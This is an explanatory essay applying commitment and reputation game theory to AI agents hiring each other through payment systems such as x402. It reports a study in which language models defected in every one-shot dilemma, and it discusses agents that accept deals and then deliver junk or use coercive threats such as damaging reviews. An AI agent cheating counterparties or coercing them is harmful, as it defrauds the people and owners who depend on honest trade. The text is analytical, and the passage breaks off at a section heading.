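# Paid commitment and reputation as foundations for cooperation among deployed AI agents

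## Why agents that deal with strangers need a reason to cooperate

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in steps. It plans, acts through software tools, checks the result and continues. Some agents can spend money, and new payment systems let them hire other agents without a person approving each deal. The two sides often know nothing about each other and may never meet again, and either can gain by cheating. Two bodies of theory that predate AI agents explain how strangers can still cooperate. In the theory of paid commitment, the parties make an agreement that costs something to arrange, and whoever breaks it pays compensation. In the theory of reputation, individuals help those who are known to have helped others.

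Suppose a company's purchasing agent wants 10,000 customer records cleaned, and an unknown agent offers to do the work for $4. The job would cost the seller $1 in computing and is worth $7 to the buyer, so an honest deal leaves each side $3 better off. The two agree to send the money and the file at the same moment, but the seller can return the file nearly untouched, and the buyer can send nothing.

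The seller then faces four possible results: $3 if both are honest, $4 for taking the money and doing no work, a loss of $1 for doing the work and getting no money, and nothing if both cheat. Game theorists study this kind of situation with the donation game, a one-off exchange in which each side may pay a cost c to give the other a larger benefit b. With b = 4 and c = 1, both players get exactly the seller's numbers (the row player's payoff comes first):

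| | Other side cooperates | Other side defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | −1, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

The buyer's real payoffs are more spread out, since a free clean file is worth $7 and paying for junk loses $4, but they fall in the same order, and that order causes the problem. If the other side cooperates, defecting earns 4 instead of 3. If the other side defects, defecting earns 0 instead of −1. Defecting earns 1 more either way, so neither player needs to guess what the other will do, and two players who reason like this both end up with 0 when they could have had 3. *Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) uses the general form of this game, which is the simplest Prisoner's Dilemma: b for cheating a cooperator, b − c for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −c for cooperating alone, where b is 4 and c is 1 in the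 example above.

Making one side go first does not help much. A buyer who must pay in advance can no longer cheat, but the seller still can, and a buyer who expects this stays away. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a game with this structure among its tests of language models. An investor and a partner get 10 each if the investor trusts and the partner shares. The partner gets 20 by keeping everything, so a sensible investor stays out and both get 4. The study ran six current models through four such dilemmas. In single meetings the models defected throughout, regardless of their size or whether they used step-by-step reasoning. The games gave the models only the stated payoffs, and a model whose owner tells it to deal honestly might behave better, though the owner profits when it cheats.

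### How strategies spread in a population

Most players in a market watch who does well instead of working out an optimal strategy. Evolutionary game theory, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price founded in the 1970s, studies how strategies spread in such a population. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) describes two interpretations of the theory. In the genetic interpretation, successful types leave more offspring. In the cultural interpretation, which is the relevant one here, players imitate those who earn more.

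A common version of imitation is the pairwise comparison process of *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* (2006). Pick two players at random from a population of N, a focal player and a role model. The focal player takes over the role model's strategy with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(w(π_f − π_r)))

where π_f and π_r are what the focal player and the role model earn on average, and w sets how much earnings matter. With w = 1, a player who earns 1 less than the role model switches with probability 0.73. A player who earns 1 more still switches with probability 0.27, so a worse strategy sometimes spreads by luck. Now and then a player also tries a strategy at random, which is the counterpart of mutation.

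If mutations are rare, the population is uniform most of the time, and what matters is whether a single newcomer with a different strategy takes over or dies out. The chance that it takes over is its fixation probability. Write T⁺_j for the probability that the number of newcomers rises from j to j + 1 in one step, and T⁻_j for the probability that it falls to j − 1. Then

ρ = 1 / (1 + Σ_{k=1}^{N−1} Π_{j=1}^{k} T⁻_j / T⁺_j)

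When both strategies earn the same, every ratio equals 1 and ρ = 1/N, the probability of taking over by luck alone. Under the imitation rule above, each ratio is e^(−w(π_new − π_old)). In the donation game with N = 100 and w = 0.1, a single defector among cooperators takes over with probability of about 0.1, compared with 0.01 by luck alone, while a single cooperator among defectors takes over about three times in a million.

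We now replace the plain cooperator with a cautious trader, who gives up 1 to vet each partner, cooperates with other cautious traders and walks away from defectors. We assume for now that vetting never fails. Two cautious traders earn 3 − 1 = 2 each. A cautious trader who meets a defector loses 1, and defectors always earn 0. Cautious traders therefore earn more than defectors when they make up more than a third of the population and less when they make up under a third, so neither strategy is always best any more. In such cases, theorists call a strategy risk-dominant if it earns more when each makes up half the population. Caution is risk-dominant here because the cautious trader averages 0.5 and the defector 0.

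A lone cautious trader takes over a population of defectors with probability of about 0.004, which is lower than chance alone would give, because the trader keeps paying for vetting and finds nobody to deal with. But a lone defector takes over a population of cautious traders with probability of only about 0.00003. Because caution is so much harder to displace than to establish, the population spends about 99% of its time in the cautious state when mutations are rare. If vetting costs more than 1.5 per deal, defection becomes risk-dominant again.

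This picture suits software well in one respect, because the strategy is a prompt, a setting or a whole agent design, which an operator can copy exactly. An operator who notices that a rival's agents earn more by delivering low-effort work can do the same without knowing any theory. Tewolde and colleagues simulate this pressure on language models by letting the models that earn more become a larger share of the population.

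It suits software less well in that owners also choose strategies deliberately. Under pure imitation, a strategy that has died out never returns. Traulsen and Hauert contrast this with "best reply", where a player picks whatever would earn most against the current population, even if nobody is using it. An owner can do that in an afternoon by reading a market's rules, finding a gap, and launching an agent that exploits it. Newcomers can also arrive together. If a third of a market's agents run on one company's model, a single update could switch them all at once, enough to reach the tipping point in the example above. So fixation probabilities are better for ranking arrangements by how well they hold up than for forecasting any particular market.

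### Two remedies

Han and colleagues list the usual solutions to the dilemma: repeated dealings, reputation, kinship and group ties, or a population structure in which the same neighbours keep meeting. Most of these depend on a relationship that strangers lack, but reputation and the solution that Han and colleagues add do not.

That addition is paid commitment. Before the exchange, one side proposes an agreement and pays the arrangement cost, ε. If the other side accepts and then defects, it owes compensation, δ. If it declines, no exchange takes place and both get 0. With δ = 2, a seller who accepts and then sends junk ends up with 4 − 2 = 2, less than the 3 from honest work. Unlike ordinary punishment, the penalty falls only on someone who knew the terms and agreed to them. The scheme passes the test of risk dominance only if ε is small enough and δ is large enough. It also needs a promise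 that the other side can believe. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay on much more powerful future systems, argues that the old idea of AI systems inspecting each other's code is a poor fit for large, opaque neural networks. Today's agents therefore need outside enforcement by someone who holds the money or can collect it.

Reputation works through indirect reciprocity, where the reward for helping comes from third parties. The seller gains 1 by cheating on the data-cleaning job, but loses 3 if it misses one honest deal later as a result. Honesty is therefore the better choice if there are future partners and the record reaches them. Tewolde and colleagues give much the same two conditions: players must see enough of each other's past and be likely to play again. Reputation requires no contracts or fines, but observers do have to rate actions as good or bad,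 and the right rating is not always obvious, for example when someone refuses to help a known cheat.

### Agent, model and owner

Paid commitment and reputation both come from theories about people and animals, in which the same individual cheats, profits and gets the bad name. With AI agents, the one that cheats, the one that profits and the one that gets the bad name can be different parties.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) break an agent into parts in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. The model is the neural network that does the planning. The harness is ordinary software that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back. A scaffold adds tools and memory. The same specification can run as many separate instances, each with its own context. The owner, whom Reid and colleagues call the "principal", is the person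 or organisation that controls the agent and receives its earnings.

When an agent cheats, its owner keeps the money and pays any compensation. A bad review is attached to a registered identity, but the tendency to cheat comes from the model and its instructions. A penalty therefore changes behaviour only if the owner responds to it. The owner can fix the prompt or replace the model, but can also drop the identity and carry on with the same agent.

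Existing systems track these links only in part. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes a payment scheme that records whoever registers an agent as its owner and lets one client control several agents. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's owner in a public registry can be different from the wallet that makes its payments. Declaring ownership is voluntary, and most participants don't do it, according to *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis from the blockchain-tracing firm TRM Labs. Visa identifies the same gap in law, where it is unclear whether the user, the platform, the model's maker or the merchant should be held responsible when an agent buys the wrong thing.

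### Three properties that strain both remedies

An agent can forget a bad deal, because a running instance knows only what its model learned in training and what its scaffold supplies. If a purchasing agent pays for junk on Monday and nobody records it, a fresh instance can buy from the same seller on Tuesday. Reputation depends on such records, and so do agreements, because a buyer who claims compensation must show what the seller promised.

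An owner whose cleaning agent has earned a good reputation can start a thousand more instances from the same specification, and it is unclear whether that reputation should cover all of them. If the instances share a fault, they may all fail in the same way. Reid and colleagues warn of such identical failures across a whole population, which a workforce of independent people would not produce. A deposit large enough to cover one bad job may be far too small to cover a thousand at once.

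Frequent model updates can make an agent's reputation out of date. Suppose an agent completes 500 jobs honestly and its owner then switches it to a cheaper model. The agent keeps its name, wallet and reviews, but the reviews are about the old model. An agreement signed before the switch still binds the owner, but the new model may be worse at keeping it, and the other party can enforce it only if the owner can be found.

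### How large the markets are

Most of the public evidence on agent payments comes from a protocol called x402. A web server answers a request with a price, and the buyer's software signs a payment, usually in a digital currency pegged to the dollar. Zhang and colleagues cite more than 160 million x402 payments in the year before June 2026, and more than 550,000 agent identities registered on blockchains by October. Chainalysis, an analysis firm, counted about 138.5 million x402 transactions by the end of September on Base, the blockchain that carries much of this traffic (Ishtiaque, 2026, *Coinbase's x402 Records 138.5M Transactions*).

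These counts are weak evidence of trade between strangers. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traced 136.7 million payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, over the 280 days to 23 June 2026. It classed 21% as fictitious because a wallet paid itself or the money went round a closed loop. Another 64% stayed inside clusters of linked wallets, which may be fakery or a platform's internal bookkeeping. At most $20.3 million was not provably manufactured, and only about $188,000 demonstrably reached an identifiable service. Inflating the count is cheap because intermediaries pay the network fees.

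Hodge looks at the buyers. After a screen for self-payment and other suspect flows on three blockchains, $25.6 million remained. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million since May 2025, appeared to come from agents. That may be too low, since the test treats a wallet that always pays the same price as a simple script, and many real agents buy one thing repeatedly.

The payments are also tiny. Jin and colleagues found 11.64 million of them in 30 days, worth $639,049 in total, or about five cents each. The $4 cleaning job would be a large order in this market, and even a ten-cent cost to arrange an agreement would exceed the value of a typical sale.

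Registrations are also a poor count of active agents. One owner can register many identities, and a good share of them don't lead to anything that works. In August 2026, Jin and colleagues found 238,206 identities on BNB Smart Chain, more than on any other network, with about one feedback record for every twenty identities. Firms that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 rarely connected agents to one another deliberately. Those that let agents deal with outsiders mostly limited them to narrow tasks such as answering customer queries.

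## Paying to arrange an agreement

In Han and colleagues' model, either player can offer the other a paid commitment, or deal, before the donation game begins. The deal has an arrangement cost ε and a compensation δ. Players meet at random, play once and know nothing about each other's past, so any cooperation in the model comes from the deal itself.

### Five strategies

Each player follows one of five fixed strategies:

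- A proposer offers the deal, pays ε if the other side accepts, and then cooperates. If the other side refuses, the proposer walks away.
- A cooperator always cooperates. It accepts every deal, because it loses nothing by promising what it would do anyway.
- A defector always defects and refuses every deal.
- A fake committer accepts the deal and then defects.
- A commitment free-rider accepts a deal and keeps it, but never offers one. If nobody offers, it defects.

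In the data-cleaning market, a free-rider would be a seller who works honestly whenever the buyer has drawn up and paid for a contract, and sends junk otherwise. The model leaves out players who propose a deal and then break it, because they always do worse than at least one of these five types.

The table shows what the player in each row earns on average against the player in each column:

| | Proposer | Cooperator | Defector | Fake committer | Free-rider |
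| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Proposer** | b − c − ε/2 | b − c − ε | 0 | δ − c − ε | b − c − ε |
| **Cooperator** | b − c | b − c | −c | −c | −c |
| **Defector** | 0 | b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Fake committer** | b − δ | b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Free-rider** | b − c | b | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two proposers need only one deal, so each pays ε half the time. A proposer who meets a fake committer pays ε for the deal and c to cooperate, and receives δ. Defectors, fake committers and free-riders never propose a deal, and without one they all defect, so they earn nothing from each other.

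A proposer walks away from a defector that refuses the agreement, because anyone who meant to cooperate would have accepted. If the proposer cooperated anyway, it would lose c. The defector loses the chance to exploit someone but suffers no penalty. The proposer doesn't lose ε, because it pays only if the other side accepts.

### Why both sides have to accept

In a simpler scheme, each player could make a binding promise to pay the other for cooperating, without the other having to accept it. Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, found that such promises can fail to secure cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even when promising is free and everyone knows the payoffs.

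Suppose mutual cooperation earns each player 2, cheating a cooperator earns 4, cooperating alone loses 1 and mutual defection earns 0. If each player promises the other 2.50 for cooperating, both do best by cooperating and end up with 2. But one player can rewrite its promise so that it hands back anything it receives for cooperating and pays the other 1.10 if the other cooperates while it defects. It then defects and earns 4 − 1.10 = 2.90. The other player still cooperates, because cooperating earns it 0.10 and defecting would earn it 0. Either player can do this, and they can't both get 2.90 when the most they can earn together is 4, so no pair of promises keeps mutual cooperation in place.

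The donation game is the borderline case. With b = 4 and c = 1, the same trick earns at most 3, which is no better than cooperating. The trick beats cooperating when cheating a cooperator gains a player more than defecting against a defector does, which will be true of many real trades.

This trick does not work on the deal in the 2013 model, because neither side owes anything until both have accepted the same terms. A player who changes its own obligations therefore also loses what the other side would have owed it.

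### The two thresholds

Risk dominance compares what two strategies earn in a population split evenly between them. Proposers risk-dominate a rival strategy if what a proposer earns from other proposers plus what it earns from rivals is more than what a rival earns from other rivals plus what it earns from proposers.

Against defectors, proposers need

(b − c − ε/2) + 0 > 0 + 0, which gives ε < 2(b − c).

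Against free-riders, they need

(b − c − ε/2) + (b − c − ε) > (b − c) + 0, which gives ε < 2(b − c)/3.

Against fake committers, they need

(b − c − ε/2) + (δ − c − ε) > (b − δ) + 0, which gives δ > c + 3ε/4.

Proposers are therefore risk-dominant against all three if ε is below 2(b − c)/3 and δ is above c + 3ε/4. The compensation has to exceed c because a cheat saves c by not cooperating. The extra 3ε/4 accounts for the arrangement cost, which proposers bear and fake committers don't.

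With b = 4 and c = 1, the arrangement cost must stay below 2. If it is 0.4, compensation (δ) must exceed 1.3. In the earlier example of the seller who accepts a deal and sends junk, δ is 2. Proposers then earn 2.8 from each other and 0.6 from a fake committer, an average of 1.7 in an evenly split population. Fake committers earn 2 from proposers and nothing from each other, an average of 1.

Now suppose the injured party collects compensation only half the time. Han and colleagues model this by replacing δ with pδ, where p is the probability of collecting. Expected compensation falls to 1, below the required 1.3. A fake committer now expects 3 from each proposer, more than the 2.8 that proposers earn from each other. A proposer who meets a fake committer expects to lose 0.4. The average payoffs become 1.2 for proposers and 1.5 for fake committers.

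That reversal greatly changes how the population develops. In a population of 100 proposers with the imitation rule used earlier (w = 0.1), a single fake committer that replaces one of them has a probability of about 0.00007 of taking over if compensation always arrives. If compensation arrives half the time, the probability is about 0.03, three times what it would be by chance alone.

A larger nominal compensation can make up for weak collection, since the requirement becomes δ > 1.3/p. The compensation must then exceed 2.6 at p = 0.5 and 13 at p = 0.1. The second figure is over three times what cooperation is worth to the person receiving it, and a seller who can disappear may never pay it. Much therefore depends on whether someone holds the money in advance, as with the deposits in the later section on escrow and stakes.

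The model also assumes that everyone agrees on who broke the deal, so a buyer who received a clean file can't collect δ by claiming it was junk. This condition may be the hardest part to arrange between software agents.

### Why free-riders set the limit on cost

In the example, the arrangement cost ε could be as high as 6 if proposers had only defectors to contend with, but free-riders lower the limit to 2. Free-riders earn the full 3 from every proposer they meet and never pay for a deal, so each increase in ε widens their lead over proposers.

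Free-riders do no damage while they are rare, since they keep their promises. With ε = 0.4, they out-earn proposers only while they make up less than about 7% of the population. Beyond that they meet each other too often, and when two of them meet, nobody proposes and both defect. But with ε = 2.5, free-riders out-earn proposers even when they make up half the population. Proposers die out, leaving nobody to offer deals, so the free-riders all defect and earn the same as ordinary defectors.

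In the 2013 simulations, where b = 2 and c = 1, proposers dominated the population most of the time when ε was low. As ε approached the limit of 0.67, free-riders began to increase, followed by defectors. Once ε passed the limit, these two groups took over.

Raising the compensation, δ, does not solve this problem. In the payoff table, δ appears only where a proposer meets a fake committer. Once δ is high enough to keep fake committers out, nobody breaks a deal, so nobody pays it. The remaining rivals either honour deals without paying to arrange them or refuse deals, and δ affects neither group. Han and colleagues accordingly found that, past a threshold, raising δ further barely changed how often proposers prevailed, and they call the arrangement cost the essential parameter.

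The limit on the arrangement cost also grows with the value of the trade. The cost must stay below two cents for a five-cent sale in which each side gains three cents, but it can be up to $2 for a $4 job in which each side gains $3.

Even below the limit, proposers don't dominate the population permanently. Plain cooperators never pay ε, so they do slightly better than the proposers around them and can spread. Any kind of defector can then invade the cooperators, and proposers eventually replace the defectors. *The Emergence of Commitments and Cooperation* (Han, Pereira and Santos, 2012) quantifies this cycle in an earlier version of the model without free-riders. With b = 2, c = 1, δ = 4 and a very low ε of 0.05, the population consisted of proposers 77% of the time, defectors 19%, and cooperators and fake committers 2% each.

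### Comparison with costly punishment

Much of the earlier work relied on costly punishment, in which a player pays ε to take δ away from someone who defected. Unlike a proposer, who receives the compensation, the punisher recovers nothing. Defectors can also avoid the proposer's penalty by refusing the deal, but they can't opt out of punishment.

Han and colleagues compared agreements with punishment at an arrangement or punishment cost of about 0.05. Punishment needed a δ of about 14 to produce as much cooperation as agreements did with a δ of 4. Players can also punish cooperators, as people have done in experiments. Agreements avoid this problem because they require consent.

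Punishment does better than agreements when ε, the cost of arranging an agreement, is large. Free-riders then outcompete the proposers, whereas a punisher can punish a free-rider who defects. So the case for agreements depends on keeping ε low or getting the other side to pay part of it.

### Sharing the cost

Suppose a proposer also asks the other side to pay half of ε, and walks away if it declines. Free-riders can then either pay their half, which removes their advantage, or refuse and earn nothing.

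If a free-rider pays its half, proposers earn b − c − ε/2 from their own kind and from the free-rider alike. The condition becomes

2(b − c − ε/2) > (b − c − ε/2) + 0, which gives ε < 2(b − c).

A fake committer who pays half the arrangement cost ε to get the deal earns b − δ − ε/2 from a proposer, who earns δ − c − ε/2. The condition on compensation becomes δ > c + ε/4.

In the running example, the limit on the arrangement cost rises from 2 to 6, and at ε = 0.4 the required compensation falls from 1.3 to 1.1. If the injured party collects half the time, the nominal compensation must exceed 2.2 instead of 2.6. The cost limit improves much more than the compensation requirement. Offering to pay the whole cost remains slightly better only when the cost is close to zero, because asking for a share then deters some partners and saves the proposer almost nothing. Han and colleagues expect that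 paying in full might also do better if it improved the proposer's reputation, which their model leaves out.

### Commitment as a bargaining weapon

A player who can commit to walking away from a deal can demand much more than half. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, illustrate this with the ultimatum game. A proposer suggests how to split 4 euros, in whole euros, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who only maximises earnings will accept 1 euro, so a selfish proposer will offer no more than that. But if the proposer knows that the responder is committed to rejecting anything below 2 euros, the proposer's best offer is an even split. The responder does best by committing to the highest minimum that the proposer will believe.

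Commitment creates no value here and only moves money from one player to the other. Akdeniz and van Veelen note that commitment that hurts the common good can also evolve. They contrast this with a trust game in which a trustor can send 3 euros, which double on the way, and the trustee decides how much to return. Without commitment, the trustor keeps the 3 euros and the trustee gets nothing. If the trustee is committed to returning 4, the trustor sends the money and ends up with 4 euros, while the trustee keeps 2.

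The 2013 model leaves out the harmful kind because the terms are the same for both sides and nobody haggles. Real contracts have prices to negotiate. The data-cleaning job costs the seller $1 and is worth $7 to the buyer, so any price in between leaves both better off. A purchasing agent with a fixed instruction never to pay more than $1.10 would leave an isolated seller with a gain of $0.10 and the agent's owner with $5.90. A selling agent that never accepts less than $6.90 could reverse that split. If these two agents meet, they make no deal and lose the $6 they could have shared.

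Owners can write such instructions in a minute, but convincing the other side that the instructions will never change is harder. Akdeniz and van Veelen stress that commitment works only if others can tell who is committed. Competition also limits what a buyer can gain from commitment, because a seller with several possible buyers will avoid the one that insists on $1.10, just as proposers in the ultimatum game would rather face responders who reject fewer offers.

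Threats are a more serious problem. Han and colleagues (2012) distinguish commitments that promise help from commitments that threaten harm. An agent might, for example, bind itself to post a damaging review of any seller who refuses it a discount. In the models so far, an agent that refuses a deal loses only the trade, so its consent to the penalty is meaningful. A market that enforces every binding promise regardless of content would enforce the threat too.

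### Paying before the answer is known

In the 2013 model, the proposer pays ε only if the other side accepts. In the 2012 version, the proposer pays even if the other side refuses, so it loses ε whenever it meets a defector. The condition against defectors then becomes (b − c − ε/2) − ε > 0, or ε < 2(b − c)/3. Defectors alone therefore impose the same limit that free-riders impose in the 2013 model.

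Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2017), in *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation*, compared the two arrangements with a method that lets strategies coexist, whereas the earlier models assumed that one strategy always takes over. In the new simulations, proposers and free-riders often settled into a stable mix. If proposers pay only after acceptance, they make up 1 − (ε/2)/(b − c − ε/2) of the mix, which is 93% with the numbers used here. The other 7% are free-riders, who do little harm because two of them meet in only about one encounter in 200.

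If proposers must pay first, their share falls to 1 − ε/(b − c), or 87%. In this case, defectors took over when Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues removed the free-riders.

A lone proposer among defectors loses ε at every meeting and earns nothing, so its strategy can't spread. But free-riders who never receive an offer earn the same as defectors, so their numbers can grow by chance. Once they exceed ε/(b − c) of the population, 13% in the example, a new proposer finds enough willing partners to cover the cost of the refusals. Proposers who pay only after acceptance don't need free-riders to get started, and removing the free-riders slightly improves cooperation.

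Market designers should let agents find out cheaply whether a partner would accept before anyone pays to set up the contract. Two programs can exchange standard terms at very little cost. The result would be different if a buyer had to pay a lawyer or lock up funds before asking.

### Institutions that reward joining

So far the players have enforced their own agreements through compensation. In *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation*, Han (2021) replaces compensation with an institution that has a budget of u per player. Both players decide whether to join. Those who form an agreement split the cost ε, and the institution either rewards members who cooperate or fines members who defect.

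Fines and rewards both work only if the budget exceeds c. Fines don't apply to those who refuse to join, so members can withstand refusers only while ε is below 2(b − c). Rewards make membership more attractive and raise this limit to 2(b − c + u). With b = 2, c = 1 and u = 2, the limit is 2 for fines and 6 for rewards. In the simulations, rewards led to more cooperation in most cases, and fines did better only when both the budget and the arrangement cost were small.

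Han then let the institution spend a fraction of its budget on bonuses for everyone willing to join, paid before anyone had cooperated or defected. This often increased cooperation even though it left less for enforcement, and it helped more when the rest of the budget went on fines. The higher the cost of joining, the larger the fraction worth spending on bonuses. But the payoffs imply that the budget left for enforcement must exceed c per player. With u = 2 and c = 1, spending more than half the budget on bonuses favours players who collect the bonus and then defect.

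Small errors in the decision to join helped slightly. If agreements sometimes fail to form by accident, members who cooperate only under an agreement outcompete those who cooperate regardless and are harder to exploit.

The comparison assumes that a unit of budget has the same effect whether it is spent on rewards or fines. Han acknowledges that rewards may cost more when most people comply, since the institution has to pay nearly everyone, while a fine that deters costs little. The model also takes the budget as given, but the operator of an agent market would have to raise it from fees. If the reward were larger than the fee, an owner could profit by making agreements between two of its own accounts. None of Han's eight strategies does this, but it would probably be among the first to appear, because much of the existing payment traffic consists of wallets paying themselves or one another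 in loops.

### Unequal roles and larger groups

In the donation game, everybody wants the same outcome. Firms choosing between technologies may do best by choosing different ones, but then they disagree about who gets the better role. *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* (Ogbo, Elgarig and Han, 2020) therefore adds a side payment to the agreement. Suppose that when two firms choose differently, the one with the advanced technology earns 5 and the one with the conventional technology earns 1. If the first firm pays 1 to arrange the deal and 1.50 to the other firm, both end up with 2.50. Whether agreements help in the paper's model depends strongly on how the deal compensates for the unequal earnings, and on how fiercely the firms compete.

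Ogbo, Song and Han (2025), in *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives*, test Han's institution on the same problem in two markets. In the richer market, if the firms choose different technologies, the one with the advanced technology earns 5 and the other earns 1. If both choose the advanced technology, each earns 2, and if both choose the conventional one, each earns 0. In the poorer market, a firm with the advanced technology earns only 2 if the other chooses the conventional one, and 0.5 if both choose the advanced one.

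They conclude that rewards work better than fines, but their detailed results are mixed. In the poorer market, the rate of coordination was up to 0.31 higher with rewards than with fines. In the richer market, it was often slightly higher with fines, by up to 0.075. Spending on joining bonuses helped only in the poorer market, where fines worked best when about 60% of the budget went to bonuses. In the richer market, coordination stayed low however the budget was split. A firm there prefers the advanced technology no matter what its rival does, so it has a strong reason to join and then ignore its assigned role. Han's finding that institutions should pay people to join therefore doesn't apply to every game.

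Agreements can also cover groups. In a public goods game, each member decides how much to contribute to something that benefits everyone. *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2015) reports that earlier models found agreements viable in these games too, provided the arrangement cost is small enough. In the group version of the technology game, Ogbo, Elgarig and Han found agreements most valuable when the best outcome requires a diverse mix of choices.

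Acceptance is harder to get from a group. If a deal needs everyone's consent and each of ten members accepts with probability 0.9, it forms only 35% of the time. A failed attempt can also leave people worse off than no attempt. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues describe a public goods experiment with human subjects in which cooperation was high when an agreement formed. When an agreement failed because some members declined, the players cooperated less than groups that had never had the option of making one.

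### Agreements that last

Two agents that trade repeatedly can pay the arrangement cost ε once and spread it over many exchanges. If they make 100 five-cent sales, a ten-cent arrangement cost comes to a tenth of a cent per sale. But one of them will eventually break the agreement by accident, and they then have to decide whether it is over.

The 2015 study models this with encounters that last ten rounds on average and players who sometimes do the opposite of what they intended. In the basic version, the first defection ends the agreement and triggers the compensation. The most successful players in this version proposed agreements, cooperated until a breach, and defected in every round after it. Retaliating this way did better than refusing to keep playing, and cooperation reached about 60% in the simulations that allowed it. However, the players could not switch to a new partner, which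 a buyer in an open market would probably do.

Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues then allowed apologies. A player who defects can pay the other a sum γ to continue the agreement. When mistakes were frequent, apologies raised cooperation well above what retaliation achieved, but only if γ was larger than c. The best results came with γ between c and δ. Far above that range, apologising cost so much that retaliation became the better strategy again.

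When the apology payment γ was below c, apologies made things worse than having none. Fake committers defected in every round, apologised every time and kept the difference between c and γ. In the error-free calculation, γ must exceed c + 3ε/4 against a defector who accepts deals without proposing them. This is also the threshold for compensation in the single game, since an apology that accompanies every defection is just compensation. The 2017 study found that free-riders, too, are mostly harmful in repeated agreements. Proposers can keep defectors out without free-riders, because even an arrangement cost paid in advance matters little over many rounds.

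Refunds from an unreliable agent would work the same way. A seller saves $1 by skipping the data-cleaning job, so if it had to refund only 50 cents for each bad file, it could send bad files every time and still earn more than an honest seller. If the buyer paid 40 cents to arrange the agreement, the refund would have to exceed $1.30.

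## How reputation sustains cooperation among strangers

Reputation works without anyone having to collect compensation, because a cheat loses money when later partners refuse to help. Models of indirect reciprocity describe this as a loop in which an agent acts, others observe and judge the action, and the agent's next partner treats it according to that judgment.

The models usually make the donation game one-sided, so that in each meeting only one player, the donor, decides whether to help the other, the recipient. Observers use an assessment rule to give the donor a good or bad reputation based on that action, and donors use an action rule to decide whom to help.

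### Image scoring and the chance of knowing a partner

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, used image scoring, the simplest assessment rule. A player's score rises by one when it helps and falls by one when it refuses, and a donor helps anyone whose score is at or above the donor's threshold. The first simulation started with 100 players with random thresholds. Helping gave the recipient b = 1 and took c = 0.1 from the donor. Players began each generation with a score of 0 and had 2.5 meetings on average, and those who earned more left more offspring. After 166 generations, every player had a threshold of 0, so they all helped newcomers and anyone who had helped at least as often as they had refused.

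A simpler version gives exact results. A player has a good score if it helped the last time it was a donor and a bad score if it refused. Defectors never help. Discriminators know a given partner's score with probability q, and they help unless they know the score is bad.

Suppose nearly everyone is a discriminator and a donor considers refusing. Refusing saves c. The bad score then lasts until the player's next turn as a donor, and in a long game it will be a recipient once, on average, before that turn comes. The donor in that meeting knows about the refusal with probability q and withholds b. Refusing therefore saves c and costs qb, so cooperation can last only if

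q > c/b

If helping gives the recipient b = 4 and takes c = 1 from the helper, cooperation lasts only if partners know a player's score more than a quarter of the time. If they know it half the time, a player who refuses to help saves 1 but loses 2 on average. If they know it a fifth of the time, the player loses only 0.8 on average and comes out ahead by refusing.

Two more conditions follow from the same model. A generation must last more than (bq + c)/(bq − c) rounds on average, where a player is either donor or recipient in each round. Discriminators must also be common enough, since a lone discriminator among defectors has nobody to reward it. If a generation lasts T rounds on average, their share must exceed (c/bq) × (T + 1)/(T − 1). For b = 4 and c = 1 this gives:

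| Chance q of knowing a partner's score | Rounds needed | Share of discriminators needed if T = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.7 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 55% |
| 0.4 | 4.3 | 69% |
| 0.3 | 11 | 92% |
| 0.25 or less | Cooperation fails | Cooperation fails |

Existing agent markets may be far from these values. BNB Smart Chain has one feedback record for about every twenty identities, so a buyer picking an identity at random would find one with a record at most 5% of the time. At q = 0.05, honesty is worthwhile only if b is more than 20 times c. Buyers probably prefer sellers with a record, so q should be higher in actual trades.

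As a population grows, each member also knows the reputations of a smaller share of the others, unless everyone can look up the same record. In Nowak and Sigmund's simulations with about ten random onlookers at each meeting, cooperative strategies made up 90% of a population of 20 over time, 47% of a population of 50 and 18% of a population of 100.

### The cost of refusing a cheat

Image scoring is flawed because it gives an agent a bad score for any refusal to help, even a refusal to help a cheater. For example, agent C has just cheated someone and has a bad score. C asks agent B, an honest discriminator, for help, and B refuses. B now has a bad score too, so when B needs help from agent A, another honest discriminator, A refuses.

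B saved 1 by refusing to help C, the cheat, but missed out on 4 when A then refused to help B, so B would have been 3 better off helping C. A's refusal also lowered A's own score, and its next partner may refuse to help it. The rule depends on honest players refusing to help cheats, but it lowers their scores when they do.

Nowak and Sigmund noted this drawback themselves. In their longer simulations, cooperation also came and went in cycles. Players who helped everyone spread by chance among the discriminators, defectors then exploited these players, and strict discriminators eventually displaced the defectors. Accidental failures to help make cooperation even harder to sustain, because they look like defection. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* credits Leimar and Hammerstein, and Panchanathan and Boyd, with showing that image scoring can't keep cooperation stable when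 such errors occur.

How much this matters in a market depends on what the market records. If sellers are rated only on jobs they accept, B can turn C away without affecting B's score. The flaw returns if the market publishes acceptance rates or expects agents to serve everyone. In *Words are not Wind*, Krellner and Han (2025) use a model like the first case, in which only actions taken under an agreement are judged, as the next section explains.

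### Taking the recipient into account

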